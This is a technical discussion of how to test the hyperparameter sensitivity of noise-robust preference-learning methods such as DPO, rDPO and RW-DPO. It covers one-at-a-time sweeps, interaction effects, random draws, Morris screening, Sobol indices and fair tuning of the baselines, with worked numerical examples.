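The search covered learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. Rates between 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ gave the best results on all three datasets, and performance dropped clearly only at the extremes. Performance also improved as the batch size increased from 64 to about 512 examples, then levelled off. This makes sense, since a larger batch gives each label more possible matches.

However, these curves cover only SelectiveRM. They show that its score is stable, but not whether its gain over standard training is stable, because that would require curves for standard training at the same learning rates and batch sizes. If standard training works best at a different learning rate, the gain could change a lot within the working range.

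The sweep of the mass quota comes closer to measuring a gain, because an ablation supplies the result for a quota of 1, where SelectiveRM has to match every label. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test labels after training with 20% of labels flipped, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Standard training | SelectiveRM, quota 1 | SelectiveRM, chosen quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
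| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.057 |

At a quota of 1, one end of the range, SelectiveRM still shows a gain on all three datasets. It keeps 80% of its gain on HelpSteer, 53% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 31% on UltraFeedback.

Pan and colleagues found that the best quota is close to one minus the flip rate, and they set it using Cleanlab, a program that estimates how many labels are wrong. Users therefore have to estimate the flip rate to set the quota, as they do to set ε in rDPO, so a sweep should include quotas based on overestimates and underestimates of that rate.

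The same analysis lists the flip rate among the hyperparameters, although it is a property of the data. SelectiveRM's error on HelpSteer rose from 0.056 to 0.063 as the flip rate increased from 5% to 20%. The corresponding table does not report errors for standard training, so the gain over standard training is known only at a flip rate of 20%.

The β′ parameter of Dr. DPO (2024) would suit a one-at-a-time sweep particularly well. The method becomes DPO at very large β′, so any gain over DPO there must be due to chance. The sweep should use more closely spaced values at small β′, where the method differs most from DPO.

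### How little of the space the lines cover

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) describes a geometric weakness of one-at-a-time sweeps. If every setting is rescaled so that its default is 0 and its range runs from −1 to 1, the possible configurations fill a square for two settings, a cube for three, and a k-dimensional cube for k. The sweep tests only points on k lines through the centre. These points are all within 1 unit of the centre, so the sweep never tests the part of the cube outside the largest ball that fits in it.

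| Number of settings | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 6 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

Suppose each of six settings is scaled to run from −1 to 1, with its default at 0. The possible combinations then form a six-dimensional cube, and changing one setting at a time never leaves the ball of radius 1 around the centre. About 92% of the cube's volume lies outside that ball, mostly toward the corners, where several settings are far from their defaults at once. Each corner is √6 ≈ 2.45 units from the centre.

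Even the 8% overstates the sweep's coverage, because the sweep tests only lines within the ball. The smallest convex region that contains all the lines fills only 1/k! of the cube, or 1/720 (0.14%) for six settings. This fraction is the same even if the defaults are off-centre, as they are for PLC-DPO.

If the effects of the settings add up, a sweep that varies one setting at a time is enough to predict the score of any combination of the tested values, even if it covers little of the space. In the PLC-DPO table, the default scores 58.3. The worst value of τ_dir lowers the score by 5.4 points, the worst γ_max by 3.3, the worst warm-up by 0.4 and the worst κ by 0.1, while τ_tie and α never fall below the default. Adding these losses predicts a score of 58.3 − 9.2 = 49.1 for the worst combination, which is slightly worse than DPO.

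This prediction is rough and probably too pessimistic, because it uses the lowest score on each line, and some of those scores were low by chance. But it shows that a method could win 24 out of 24 comparisons and still have no gain at some configuration inside the same ranges. If the settings interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another, the corner could be much worse or better than the sum suggests, and testing more points on the same lines would not reveal this.

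### Why such sweeps are still worth running

The part of the cube around the default is worth testing because many users start from the published configuration and change one setting, which keeps them on the lines. The geometric objection matters more for someone who moves a method to a new model or dataset and has to change the learning rate, the batch size and β together.

Results are also easy to interpret when only one setting varies. In a deterministic simulation, any change in the result must come from that setting. In training runs, a change may also come from the seed, but repeated runs can separate the two effects. When several settings change at once, the reader cannot tell which of them caused a difference, even a large and certain one.

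Sweeps are much more useful for refuting a claim of robustness than for confirming one, and a clear failure at a single value also shows users which setting to be careful with. In Liao and colleagues' sweep of β, for example, DPO did much worse at every value except 0.01. That result is enough to show that the setting is fragile, without a test of six dimensions.

With a limited budget, it may be sensible to start with the two ends of each range and add points only where something looks wrong. For six settings this takes 12 runs instead of 24, and the other 12 can go to repeated seeds. However, a dip in the middle could go unnoticed. In the PLC-DPO sweep, the ends of the τ_dir range scored 60.1 and 56.5, and a value between those ends gave the lowest score, 52.9. Testing only the ends would have missed this dip, if it is real.

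## Varying several settings together

The estimate of 49.1 for PLC-DPO's worst combination assumed that its settings don't interact. To measure an interaction between two settings, an experimenter picks a low and a high value for each, trains all four combinations and computes a difference of differences:

interaction = [ y(high, high) − y(low, high) ] − [ y(high, low) − y(low, low) ]

Here y(high, low) is the score with the first setting high and the second low. The first bracket is the effect of raising the first setting while the second setting is high, and the second bracket is the same effect while the second setting is low. If the effects of the two settings are additive, the result is zero.

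A method's gain over DPO is the difference between their scores, so if the gain changes with the learning rate, the learning rate and the choice of method interact.

Interactions take many runs to measure because each estimate combines the errors of four configurations. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, an interaction measured with one run per configuration has a standard error of 4.8 points. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 16 seeds for each of the four configurations, according to the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used. That is 64 runs in total, four times as many as it takes to detect a 2-point difference between two configurations.

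In an invented example, two settings, x₁ and x₂, are coded −1, 0 and 1, with 0 as the default, and the gain is 8 − 10·x₁·x₂. Sweeping each setting separately, with the other at its default, always gives a gain of 8, so it misses that the gain falls to −2 when both settings are 1 or both are −1.

| Gain | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | −2 | 8 | 18 |
| x₁ = 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
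| x₁ = 1 | 18 | 8 | −2 |

The method loses to DPO by 2 points at two corners of the grid and beats it by 18 at the other two. The interaction computed from the corners is (−2 − 18) − (18 + 2) = −40. The two one-at-a-time sweeps cover only the middle row and the middle column, where the gain is 8 at every point, so an experimenter who ran only those sweeps would report that neither setting matters.

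Real interactions are seldom this clear-cut, but some are easy to anticipate. In *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward models that learn from the strength of preferences, learning rate and number of epochs were among the settings with a meaningful effect. Both control how much the model trains, so a high value of one may be harmless only when the other is low. The study varied six settings for both its own method and the standard one, but only one at a time, so its curves can't show whether learning rate and number of epochs interact in this way.

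### The number of epochs and the lead of rDPO

Luo and colleagues scored their language models after one and two epochs, always against a model trained with DPO for two epochs on unflipped labels. The win rates in the table are averages over flip rates of 10, 20 and 30%.

| Method | One epoch | Two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 40.7 |
| rDPO | 30.4 | 45.3 |
| cDPO | 29.3 | 36.8 |

rDPO leads DPO by 0.4 points after one epoch and by 4.6 after two. This interaction of 4.2 points has a standard error of about 0.55, counting only the variation between training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Someone who swept ε using only one-epoch runs might conclude that rDPO does nothing and miss its benefit at two epochs.

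The loss formulas suggest a reason. At the start of training every margin is zero, and the gradient with respect to each margin has size 0.5 for DPO, 0.5/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO and 0.5·(1 − 2ε) for cDPO. Each size is the same for every pair, so all three methods initially push the model in the same direction. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients and largely removes the constant factors. The methods can start to differ only once the margins have grown, which is slow at β = 0.01. The accuracies after one epoch fit this explanation, at 65.7% for both DPO and rDPO and 65.6% for cDPO.

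The same calculation isn't possible with RW-DPO's own scores. Its one-epoch runs used a cut of c = 0.5 and its two-epoch runs used c = 0.85, so the number of epochs and the cut changed together.

### The saturation weight and the cut

The other case comes from inside RW-DPO, where the cut c decides when a pair's weight w starts to fall and the saturation weight, w_sat, decides how far it must fall before a reversal. Whether w can ever fall that far depends on both settings. For a pair that the model contradicts as strongly as possible, each update replaces w with

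new w = v/(1 + v), where v = (e^c − 1) · (1 − log w/log w_sat)

and once w is at or below w_sat, the next update sets it to 0, a full reversal.

With c = 0.5 and w_sat = 0.1, repeated updates lower the weight from 1 to 0.39, 0.28, 0.22, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.099. The last value is below 0.1, so the next update reverses the pair. With c = 1 and the same w_sat, the weight stops falling at 0.56, so the pair keeps training in the direction of its label, but more weakly, no matter how many times the update is repeated.

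Luo and colleagues calculated the outcome for a range of values. In the table, entries marked "stops at" give the lowest weight a pair can reach when reversal is impossible. The other entries give the standardized margin below which the method reverses a pair.

| Cut c | Reversal needs w_sat above | w_sat = 0.005 | w_sat = 0.1 | w_sat = 0.3 | w_sat = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | stops at 0.34 | −1.75 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
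| 0.85 | 0.173 | stops at 0.54 | stops at 0.48 | −1.32 | −0.91 |
| 1 | 0.224 | stops at 0.61 | stops at 0.56 | −1.87 | −1.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.408 | stops at 0.77 | stops at 0.75 | stops at 0.72 | −2.29 |

Sweeping w_sat from 0.005 to 0.3 at c = 1.5 moves the lowest possible weight only from 0.77 to 0.72, and the scores will almost certainly look flat. At c = 0.5, the same sweep goes from fully reversing no pairs to reversing every pair with a margin below −0.60. The claim that RW-DPO is insensitive to the saturation weight could therefore be accurate at c = 1.5 but badly wrong at c = 0.5.

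The effect on the final score is less clear, because Luo and colleagues don't publish scores for each combination of c and w_sat. In their simulations with random flips, tuning both settings gave an average relative error of 0.381, only slightly lower than the 0.393 from fixing w_sat at 0.005 and tuning only c. In simulations where only clear-cut pairs were flipped, w_sat = 0.3 at c = 1 reversed between 27% and 85% of the flips, depending on how clear-cut the pairs were, while w_sat = 0.005 reversed none. Yet w_sat = 0.3 estimated the direction of the preference no better. So the settings can interact strongly in what the algorithm does and still barely change the measured outcome.

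Luo and colleagues also suggest reducing the problem by replacing w_sat with the reversal margin itself. The user would then choose one threshold for down-weighting a pair and another for reversing it, both in the same units. Each threshold would keep its meaning when the other changes, which should make separate sweeps easier to trust.

### Grids and random draws

The obvious way to find interactions is to train every combination, but six settings with four values each need 4⁶ = 4,096 runs. A two-epoch RW-DPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took Luo and colleagues about 3.2 hours on an RTX 4090 graphics card and 5.4 hours on an older RTX 3090. At those speeds, the whole grid would take one card about 1.5 to 2.5 years, not counting any DPO runs.

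A small grid can be worth running, though. Two values for each of six settings give 64 combinations, and every run helps to measure every interaction. Each of the four scores in the formula becomes an average of 16 runs, so the standard error falls from 4.8 points to 1.2. However, two values can't show a peak or a dip between them.

Grids over two settings are also feasible. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests twelve combinations of learning rate and training duration on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and presents the results as a description of sensitivity, without picking a winner. However, it uses only one seed and 224 prompts. The standard error of a single win rate is up to 3.3 points, and that of an interaction computed from four such win rates could be as high as 6.7 points. In the same paper's comparison of methods, DPO with a fixed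 margin beats plain DPO with a win rate of 52.23%, five prompts above parity.

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) makes the standard argument against grids and proposes drawing each configuration independently and uniformly from the same ranges. If only one of two settings affects the score, a grid of nine runs tests three values of that setting, three times each, while nine random draws test nine values. The larger grid above would test only four learning rates in 4,096 runs. With random search, adding irrelevant settings doesn't reduce the number of values tested for the settings that matter.

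In Bergstra and Bengio's experiments with the small neural networks of the time, random search matched or beat grid search in a fraction of the computing time. Against a careful mix of manual and grid search over 32 settings, it did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one. Those tests compared how well the methods found the best configuration, but random draws are also useful for sensitivity analysis because they form a fair sample of the space. This let Bergstra and Bengio treat 256 runs as 32 separate searches of 8 runs each and measure how good a search of 8 runs usually is. Dividing runs this way also gives direct evidence for the small-budget claim about a noise-robust method, provided DPO is evaluated the same way.

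They also point out that an experimenter can add draws later or ignore failed ones. Ignoring a run is fine if it failed because a computer crashed. But if training diverged because the learning rate was too high, the failure is a result, and leaving it out would make the method look more robust than it is.

### Morris screening

Max Morris published a design for slow computer simulations in 1991 that falls between separate sweeps and full grids. The experimenter starts from a random configuration and changes one setting at a time by a large step until each has changed once. Unlike in an ordinary sweep, no setting goes back to its default, so each change is made with a different combination of the other settings. For k settings, one path takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect per setting. The experimenter then repeats this from new random starting points, changing the settings in a new random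 order each time.

The average absolute value of a setting's effects shows whether the setting matters at all. The standard deviation of the effects shows whether they depend on the context, either because the setting interacts with others or because the response to it is nonlinear.

In the invented case, raising x₁ from −1 to 1 has an effect of +20 on a path that starts at (−1, −1) and −20 on a path that starts at (−1, 1). The plain average is 0, but the average absolute effect is 20 and the spread is large, as happens with an interaction. The two paths take six runs, one more than the two sweeps that showed no effect.

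In a simulation with no random component, any nonzero effect is real, but training runs are noisy. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.4, and a setting with no effect will still show an average absolute effect of 2.7. An experimenter has to compare the screening results with 2.7 points, because comparing them with zero would make every setting look important.

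### Tuning in two stages

Most papers on preference learning don't use any of these designs. To save compute, they usually tune one setting, keep the best value and then tune the next. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) notes that simple hill climbing on each setting individually would be enough if the settings did not interact.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe such a search in unusual detail in *Pre-DPO*. Their method trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then starts again from the original model and uses the trained one as the reference for a new round of DPO. For DPO, they first fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1. They then tried four other learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, with the best values of β.

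In the main text they report carrying forward only the best value of β, but in the appendix they report carrying forward the two best. The appendix version takes 15 runs (7 + 8) out of 35 possible combinations, and the main-text version takes 11. The appendix version skips the five rejected values of β at every learning rate except the one used in the first stage, which accounts for the other 20 combinations.

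This is a problem if the best β depends on the learning rate, and it easily could, because a small β and a high learning rate both let the model move further from its reference. Pan and colleagues list 16 tuned configurations across their models and methods. In 13 of them, the final learning rate differs from the 6 × 10⁻⁷ at which the search chose β (and, for SimPO, γ). Nine of the 16 ended at 1 × 10⁻⁶, the top of the range.

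The two-stage search aimed to find a good configuration with reasonable effort, and their chosen settings may still be good. But such a search is weak evidence about sensitivity. In the invented case, varying x₁ with x₂ at 0 gives a tie at 8. If the experimenter keeps x₁ = 0, the second stage gives 8 everywhere, and the search misses both the 18 and the −2. If the experimenter instead picks x₁ = 1, the second stage gives 18, 8 and −2.

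Carrying two values of β forward is better for tuning, and it would also let a reader check whether the learning rate affects scores in the same way at both values. That check requires the scores for both values at all five learning rates, but Pan and colleagues report only the winning settings.

### What 59 successful draws show

Suppose an experimenter draws n configurations independently at random, and the new method beats DPO in every one. If the method beats DPO in a share q of the configuration space, the probability of this result is qⁿ. For q = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 0.0485, and it is lower for any smaller q. So after 59 successes in 59 draws, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the gain survives in at least 95% of the sampled space.

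Fifty-nine draws are enough whether there are six settings or sixty, because the calculation doesn't depend on the number of settings, whereas a grid grows rapidly with each one added. Showing that the gain holds in at least 80% of the space takes 14 draws, 90% takes 29, and 99% takes 299. A single failure among the 59 lowers the share that can be claimed to about 92%. The 24 wins in the PLC-DPO sweep don't qualify, because those configurations all lie on six lines through the default. If they had been random draws from the whole space, they would have supported a share of 88%.

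The claim covers only a share of the space, and the gain could be negative in the rest. If x₁ and x₂ in the invented case can take any value between −1 and 1, the gain is negative in only 1.1% of the square, near two of its corners. Fifty-nine random draws would miss those regions 53% of the time. The statement about 95% of the space would be true, but a user whose settings fell in one of those regions would still do worse than with DPO.

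The share also depends on the distribution from which the experimenter draws the settings. Suppose a method fails only when β is below 0.02, and the range is 0.01 to 1. If the draws are uniform in the logarithm of β, the method fails on about 15% of them. If they are uniform in β itself, it fails on about 1%. The experimenter has to fix the range, the distribution and the number of draws before seeing any scores, and has to report the range and the distribution.

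Chance variation weakens the argument further, because the experimenter sees measured gains instead of true ones. If each method is run once per configuration, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, a configuration with a true gain of −2 will appear to have a positive gain 28% of the time. If all the failing configurations were like this, 59 successes would limit their share to only 6.9% instead of 5%. Errors in the other direction cause more trouble. A method whose true gain is 4 points everywhere would show a loss in about 12% of the draws, or 7 of the 59.

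The draws also have to be independent, so the experimenter can't compare all 59 against a single DPO run. If only the new method's own settings vary, the experimenter can compare against the average of several DPO seeds instead. If shared settings such as the learning rate also vary, DPO needs its own run for each draw, so 59 draws require 118 runs.

### Dividing the variance of the gain

Random draws can also show which settings are responsible for changes in the gain. The usual tool is functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits the gain G into parts:

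G = g₀ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant g₀ is the average gain over the whole space. To get gᵢ, the experimenter fixes setting i at one value, averages the gain over all values of the other settings and subtracts g₀. To get gᵢⱼ, the experimenter fixes settings i and j, averages over the rest and subtracts g₀, gᵢ and gⱼ, which leaves only their interaction. If the settings vary independently, the variances of these parts add up to V, the total variance of the gain.

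Two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol follow from this. The first-order index of setting i is the variance of gᵢ divided by V, so it measures only the setting's own average effect. The total index also includes every interaction involving that setting.

In the invented case, g₀ is 8. Averaging over x₂ gives 8 at every value of x₁, so g₁ is zero everywhere, and g₂ is zero for the same reason. The only remaining term is the interaction, −10·x₁·x₂. Its variance over the nine combinations is 100 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 44.4, which is all of V. Both first-order indices are therefore 0 and both total indices are 1. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts toward every setting involved. A total index far above the first-order index means that separate sweeps of that setting are unreliable.

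Papers on tuning normally apply these indices to the raw score, but a test of robustness should apply them to the gain, which can give completely different results. In the earlier invented table, method B scores between 44 and 56 depending on the learning rate, while its gain over DPO is always 4. The learning rate explains all the variance in B's score and none in its gain. Conversely, if a new method keeps the same score at a learning rate where DPO collapses, the learning rate affects the method's gain but not its score.

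An index also gives only a share of V, so a setting can have an index of 1 even when the gain always stays between 7 and 9. A report should therefore give V and the lowest observed gain alongside the indices. V also includes chance variation unless the experimenter subtracts it. With one run of each method per configuration and a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.4 points, noise would add 11.5 to the variance of 44.4 and make up about a fifth of the total.

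Direct estimates of Sobol indices commonly take thousands of runs. *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) avoids this by fitting a random forest to existing runs. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the space of settings into boxes and predicts one score per box. To average over a setting, the program weights the boxes by their size, which is exact and fast. The disagreement between trees roughly indicates the uncertainty. According to *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026), this method has become a standard way to analyse completed tuning runs.

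Hutter and colleagues found that a few settings accounted for most of the variation, even in programs with hundreds of settings. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), however, reports that every single setting and every pair accounted for only a small share of the variance, because a few configurations with very high errors dominated it. These errors occurred only when several settings took particular values together, and computing the larger interactions was infeasible. A noise-robust method that breaks down at a few combinations of settings would produce the same pattern, and a list of its worst configurations would be more informative than any importance index.

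The forest is also an approximation, and it may do badly on the kind of interaction that matters here. Decision trees choose each split for its immediate benefit. In the invented case, splitting on x₁ or x₂ alone leaves an average gain of 8 on both sides, so neither improves a tree's predictions as a first split. With a few dozen noisy runs, the forest might miss the pattern altogether.

*HyperSHAP* (2025) instead uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for each interaction among the settings involved. It reports that searching over only its two highest-ranked settings gave better results than searching over the two ranked highest by functional ANOVA. But it ranked the ANOVA settings by their individual importance, so this isn't a test against total indices.

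No published study of noisy preference learning appears to have used Sobol indices or functional ANOVA, either on raw scores or on gains. The studies discussed so far use separate sweeps, small grids or the results of tuning. Anyone who has stored a few hundred runs of DPO and a robust method, with settings that vary across runs but match between the two methods, could do the analysis without training new models.

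### A plan for 80 runs

Few experimenters have the computing time for hundreds of runs. The plan below is for a method like RW-DPO with six settings to vary: two of its own (c and w_sat) and four that it shares with DPO (learning rate, β, batch size and adapter rank). The hours are for one graphics card at 3.2 or 5.4 hours per run, assuming DPO takes as long as RW-DPO. They exclude the time needed to generate and judge the answers.

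| Stage | Runs | Hours on an RTX 4090 | Hours on an RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 24 | 77 | 130 |
| Sample jointly | 40 | 128 | 216 |
| Rerun on new seeds | 16 | 51 | 86 |
| Total | 80 | 256 | 432 |

The total is about 11 days on the faster card and 18 on the slower one. Training for one epoch would roughly halve the time, but the rDPO results show how misleading the shorter runs could be. Screening for a claim about two-epoch training has to use two-epoch runs.

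The screening stage uses two Morris paths, each with seven RW-DPO runs and five DPO runs. DPO needs fewer because it has to be retrained only when a shared setting changes. If runs vary as much as those of Luo and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a shared setting with no effect on the gain will show an average absolute effect above 3.8 points only 5% of the time. For c and w_sat, that threshold is 2.7 points. The screen is mainly meant to set the ranges for the next stage. It is reasonable to exclude a region where both methods do worse than the model before preference learning, since nobody would train there, but a region where only RW-DPO fails has to stay in.

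The experimenter should draw 20 random configurations from the fixed ranges and train both methods on each. All six settings should vary, even those that seemed unimportant in the screen, because varying them doesn't make random sampling less effective and the screen's two paths are too few to rule a setting out. If all 20 gains are positive, the experimenter can claim with 95% confidence that the gain survives in at least 86% of the space, subject to the same caveats about noise. The screening runs don't count toward the 20, since they helped to set the ranges. Twenty configurations are too few for a functional ANOVA of six settings, which have 15 pairwise interactions alone.

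To check whether the lowest gain reflects a real failure, an experimenter can retrain both methods on that configuration and on the default, using four new seeds and new draws of flipped labels for each. The lowest of 20 measured gains will look about 3 points too low even if all the true gains are equal, so the new averages should leave out the original runs. With four seeds, the standard error is about 0.85 points for each gain and 1.2 points for the difference between them, which is enough to distinguish a real drop of 3 or 4 points from bad luck.

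If only the method's own settings vary, the experimenter can skip the screen and the matching DPO runs, and use the 80 runs for 59 random draws, 5 seeds of DPO and 16 reruns. This supports the 95% claim with the same number of runs. It is the better choice for users who will keep the published learning rate and β, but a poor one for those who have to retune them for a new model.

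## Giving the baselines the same tuning

A gain over DPO can come from tuning alone. Papers often search a grid of settings for the new method and compare its best run with a baseline at default settings. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) criticises this habit because it doesn't show users which method will do better within their search budget.

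A tuned baseline can score much higher than a default one. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, trained the open chat model Zephyr-7B with DPO on human preferences. At the common default of β = 0.1, it scored 6.72 on MT-Bench, slightly below the starting model's 6.75. With a tuned β of 0.00625, it scored 7.18. A new method scoring 7.0 would have beaten default DPO by 0.28 points but lost to tuned DPO by 0.18. Part of the gain from tuning may be luck, since MT-Bench is small.

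### How β and training length change the opponent

These two settings affect how much of DPO's gradient comes from wrong labels. Suppose a share ρ of labels is flipped and the model has learned the true preferences equally well on every pair, so that the log-ratios of the better and worse responses always differ by D. A correctly labelled pair then has a margin of βD and a flipped pair has −βD. DPO gives flipped pairs e^(βD) times as much weight, so their share of the total is

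share from wrong labels = ρ·e^(βD) / ( ρ·e^(βD) + 1 − ρ )

At ρ = 0.2, the share starts at 20%. By D = 10, it has risen to 40% for β = 0.1 but only 22% for β = 0.01. When the share reaches 50%, the right and wrong labels cancel, and DPO can reduce its loss further only by memorising individual pairs. This happens at D = 14 for β = 0.1 and D = 139 for β = 0.01. With a large β and long training, DPO therefore learns many of the wrong labels. A small β delays this but lets the model drift further from its reference.

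The training losses in the Zephyr experiment fit this explanation. The loss ended at 0.031 with β = 0.1 and at 0.219 with β = 0.00625. If the model trained with β = 0.1 had been undecided about 5% of the labels, those pairs alone would have contributed 0.035 to the loss, so it must have learned almost every label, presumably including the wrong ones.

Training DPO too briefly also makes it a weak baseline. The table uses the one-epoch and two-epoch win rates reported by Luo and colleagues, all measured against DPO trained for two epochs on unflipped labels.

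| Flip rate | DPO, one epoch | PLC-DPO, one epoch | Gain | DPO, two epochs | PLC-DPO, two epochs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8 | 48.5 | 10.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 33.6 | 44.8 | 11.2 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 7.8 |
| 20% | 30.1 | 40.2 | 10.1 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 26.4 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 19.5 |

After one epoch, PLC-DPO leads DPO by about 10 points even without added flips. But DPO trained for two epochs beats one-epoch PLC-DPO by 1 to 2 points at every flip rate. Much of the one-epoch gain therefore seems to come from faster learning, which DPO could match with a longer run or perhaps a higher learning rate. PLC-DPO's two-epoch gains over DPO look much more like noise robustness, since they grow from 3.8 to 19.5 points as the flip rate rises.

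Cho and colleagues trained for one epoch, but on about 64,000 pairs, which gave roughly 1,000 updates, compared with 621 in the two-epoch runs here. Their DPO was therefore probably less undertrained. It also clearly improved on the model before preference learning, which won only 16% of UltraFeedback prompts against DPO for Qwen2.5-7B, and 22% and 35% for the two smaller models. Beating the starting model is a useful minimum check on a baseline, but it can't show that the baseline is at its best.

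### What the PLC-DPO and RW-DPO comparisons held equal

Cho and colleagues gave all methods the same shared settings, with β = 0.01 except where a method needed a different scale. According to their appendix, the settings specific to each baseline follow the original papers, documentation and code. The appendix doesn't list the values, so readers can't tell which ε they used for cDPO or which β′ for Dr. DPO.

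Sharing settings prevents the new method from winning through a better learning rate, but the shared settings may still favor it. If β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ happen to suit PLC-DPO better than DPO, PLC-DPO has an advantage in every run. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report a search over β or the learning rate for DPO.

Luo and colleagues reused the PLC-DPO recipe for their language-model runs, so they didn't pick shared settings that favour their own method. They ran PLC-DPO with its released preset and gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate.

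| Choice | Who it probably favours |
|---|---|
| β and learning rate from the PLC-DPO recipe, with no search for DPO | PLC-DPO, and perhaps RW-DPO |
| PLC-DPO's preset, which its designers justified on their own evaluation sets | PLC-DPO |
| RW-DPO's cut, chosen within the same experiment | RW-DPO |
| True flip rate for rDPO | rDPO |
| True flip rate for cDPO | cDPO's rivals |

The cDPO scores in the last row may be surprising. The cDPO loss equals the expected DPO loss after a further share ε of the labels is flipped at random. With ε set to the real flip rate ρ, cDPO therefore trains as if 18, 32 and 42% of the labels were wrong when the real rates are 10, 20 and 30%. Consistent with this, cDPO scored 36.6 at a real flip rate of 20%, closer to DPO's 34.5 at 30% than to DPO's 41.7 at 20%. Because cDPO with ε = 0 is DPO, a search over ε that included zero would have let cDPO match DPO. The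 result is therefore fair evidence against setting ε to the true flip rate but weak evidence against a tuned cDPO.

Setting ε to the true noise rate gives rDPO information that a user would not have, but a smaller ε could score better on a finite dataset because it has lower variance. A strong rDPO baseline would therefore be tuned over several values of ε, including the true rate.

Wang and colleagues treat the assumed flip rate of their own loss, UDPO, as a setting to tune, through a constant a that should equal ε/(1 − ε). The same solution is open to rDPO. A fair comparison could use one list for both, such as ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for rDPO and a = 0, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.43 for UDPO. They also prove that UDPO still has the right optimum if the user overestimates the noise, which would be a practical advantage over rDPO, and testing both methods on the same list would show whether it matters.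 (The proof assumes that the truly better response always wins when there is no noise.)

### The 2024 grid of DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO

Ahrabian and colleagues retrained every method themselves and looked at the whole range of results instead of only the best. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length. The base model was Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. They trained on a filtered part of SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and tested on prompts from a different source, HH-RLHF. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

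The study combined each method's own settings with the same set of learning rates for all methods and with one or three epochs, at a fixed batch size of 256. It took about 86,000 GPU hours in total, or two weeks on a cluster of 256 GPUs.

| Method | Values of its own settings | Combinations | Best mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| LN-DPO | β = 1.0 to 3.5 in steps of 0.5 | 6 | 0.3% higher |
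| SimPO | β = 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5; γ = 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 | 2.7% higher |

The three methods' best scores were within 0.05 points of each other. When the best models answered the same prompts, SimPO beat DPO on 51.1% of them and lost on 47.5%. SimPO's answers were also 23% shorter, which many users would count as an improvement. The methods differed more clearly away from their best settings. DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best configuration and the one at the 75th percentile, while the other two methods declined less. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the model before preference learning. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore recommend SimPO as a starting point for users who can't run a wide search.

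Part of this difference may come from the ranges. DPO's β varied by a factor of 50, while SimPO's β varied by a factor of 2.5 and its γ by a factor of about 3. A wider range includes more bad values, which lowers the 75th percentile even if the method is no more fragile. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened the ranges until the results levelled off or became extremely variable, which is a sensible rule. But SimPO did better on average at lower β, and they recommend 1.0 or 1.5, so the best value may lie below the range they tried. Going lower might have improved SimPO's best score, or it might have revealed a sharp drop like the one they found for DPO.

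Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that LN-DPO might be less sensitive to wrong labels, because it requires a larger margin on pairs that the reference model already separates, but they flipped no labels and didn't test this. The models and the judge are also old. The design is still worth copying for noise-robust methods, with the full grid repeated at two or three flip rates, since the best β for DPO on clean labels may not be the best when 30% of labels are flipped.

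### What a larger grid is worth

A method with more hyperparameters is usually tried in more configurations, which makes a high best score more likely by luck. If scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 is 1.95 above it. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, a method tried in 24 configurations would appear to beat an equally good one tried in 5 by 1.9 points on average.

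In the 2024 grid, SimPO's best score was about 0.04 points above DPO's. SimPO had 24 combinations to DPO's 5, and a standard deviation of 0.055 points between combinations would be enough for that difference alone to produce the lead. This estimate is rough. Neighbouring values of γ probably give similar scores, so the 24 combinations amount to fewer than 24 independent draws, and every combination was also run with several learning rates, which further reduces the advantage of the larger grid. Because the unequal grids favoured SimPO, they strengthen the finding that DPO's best score is nearly as good.

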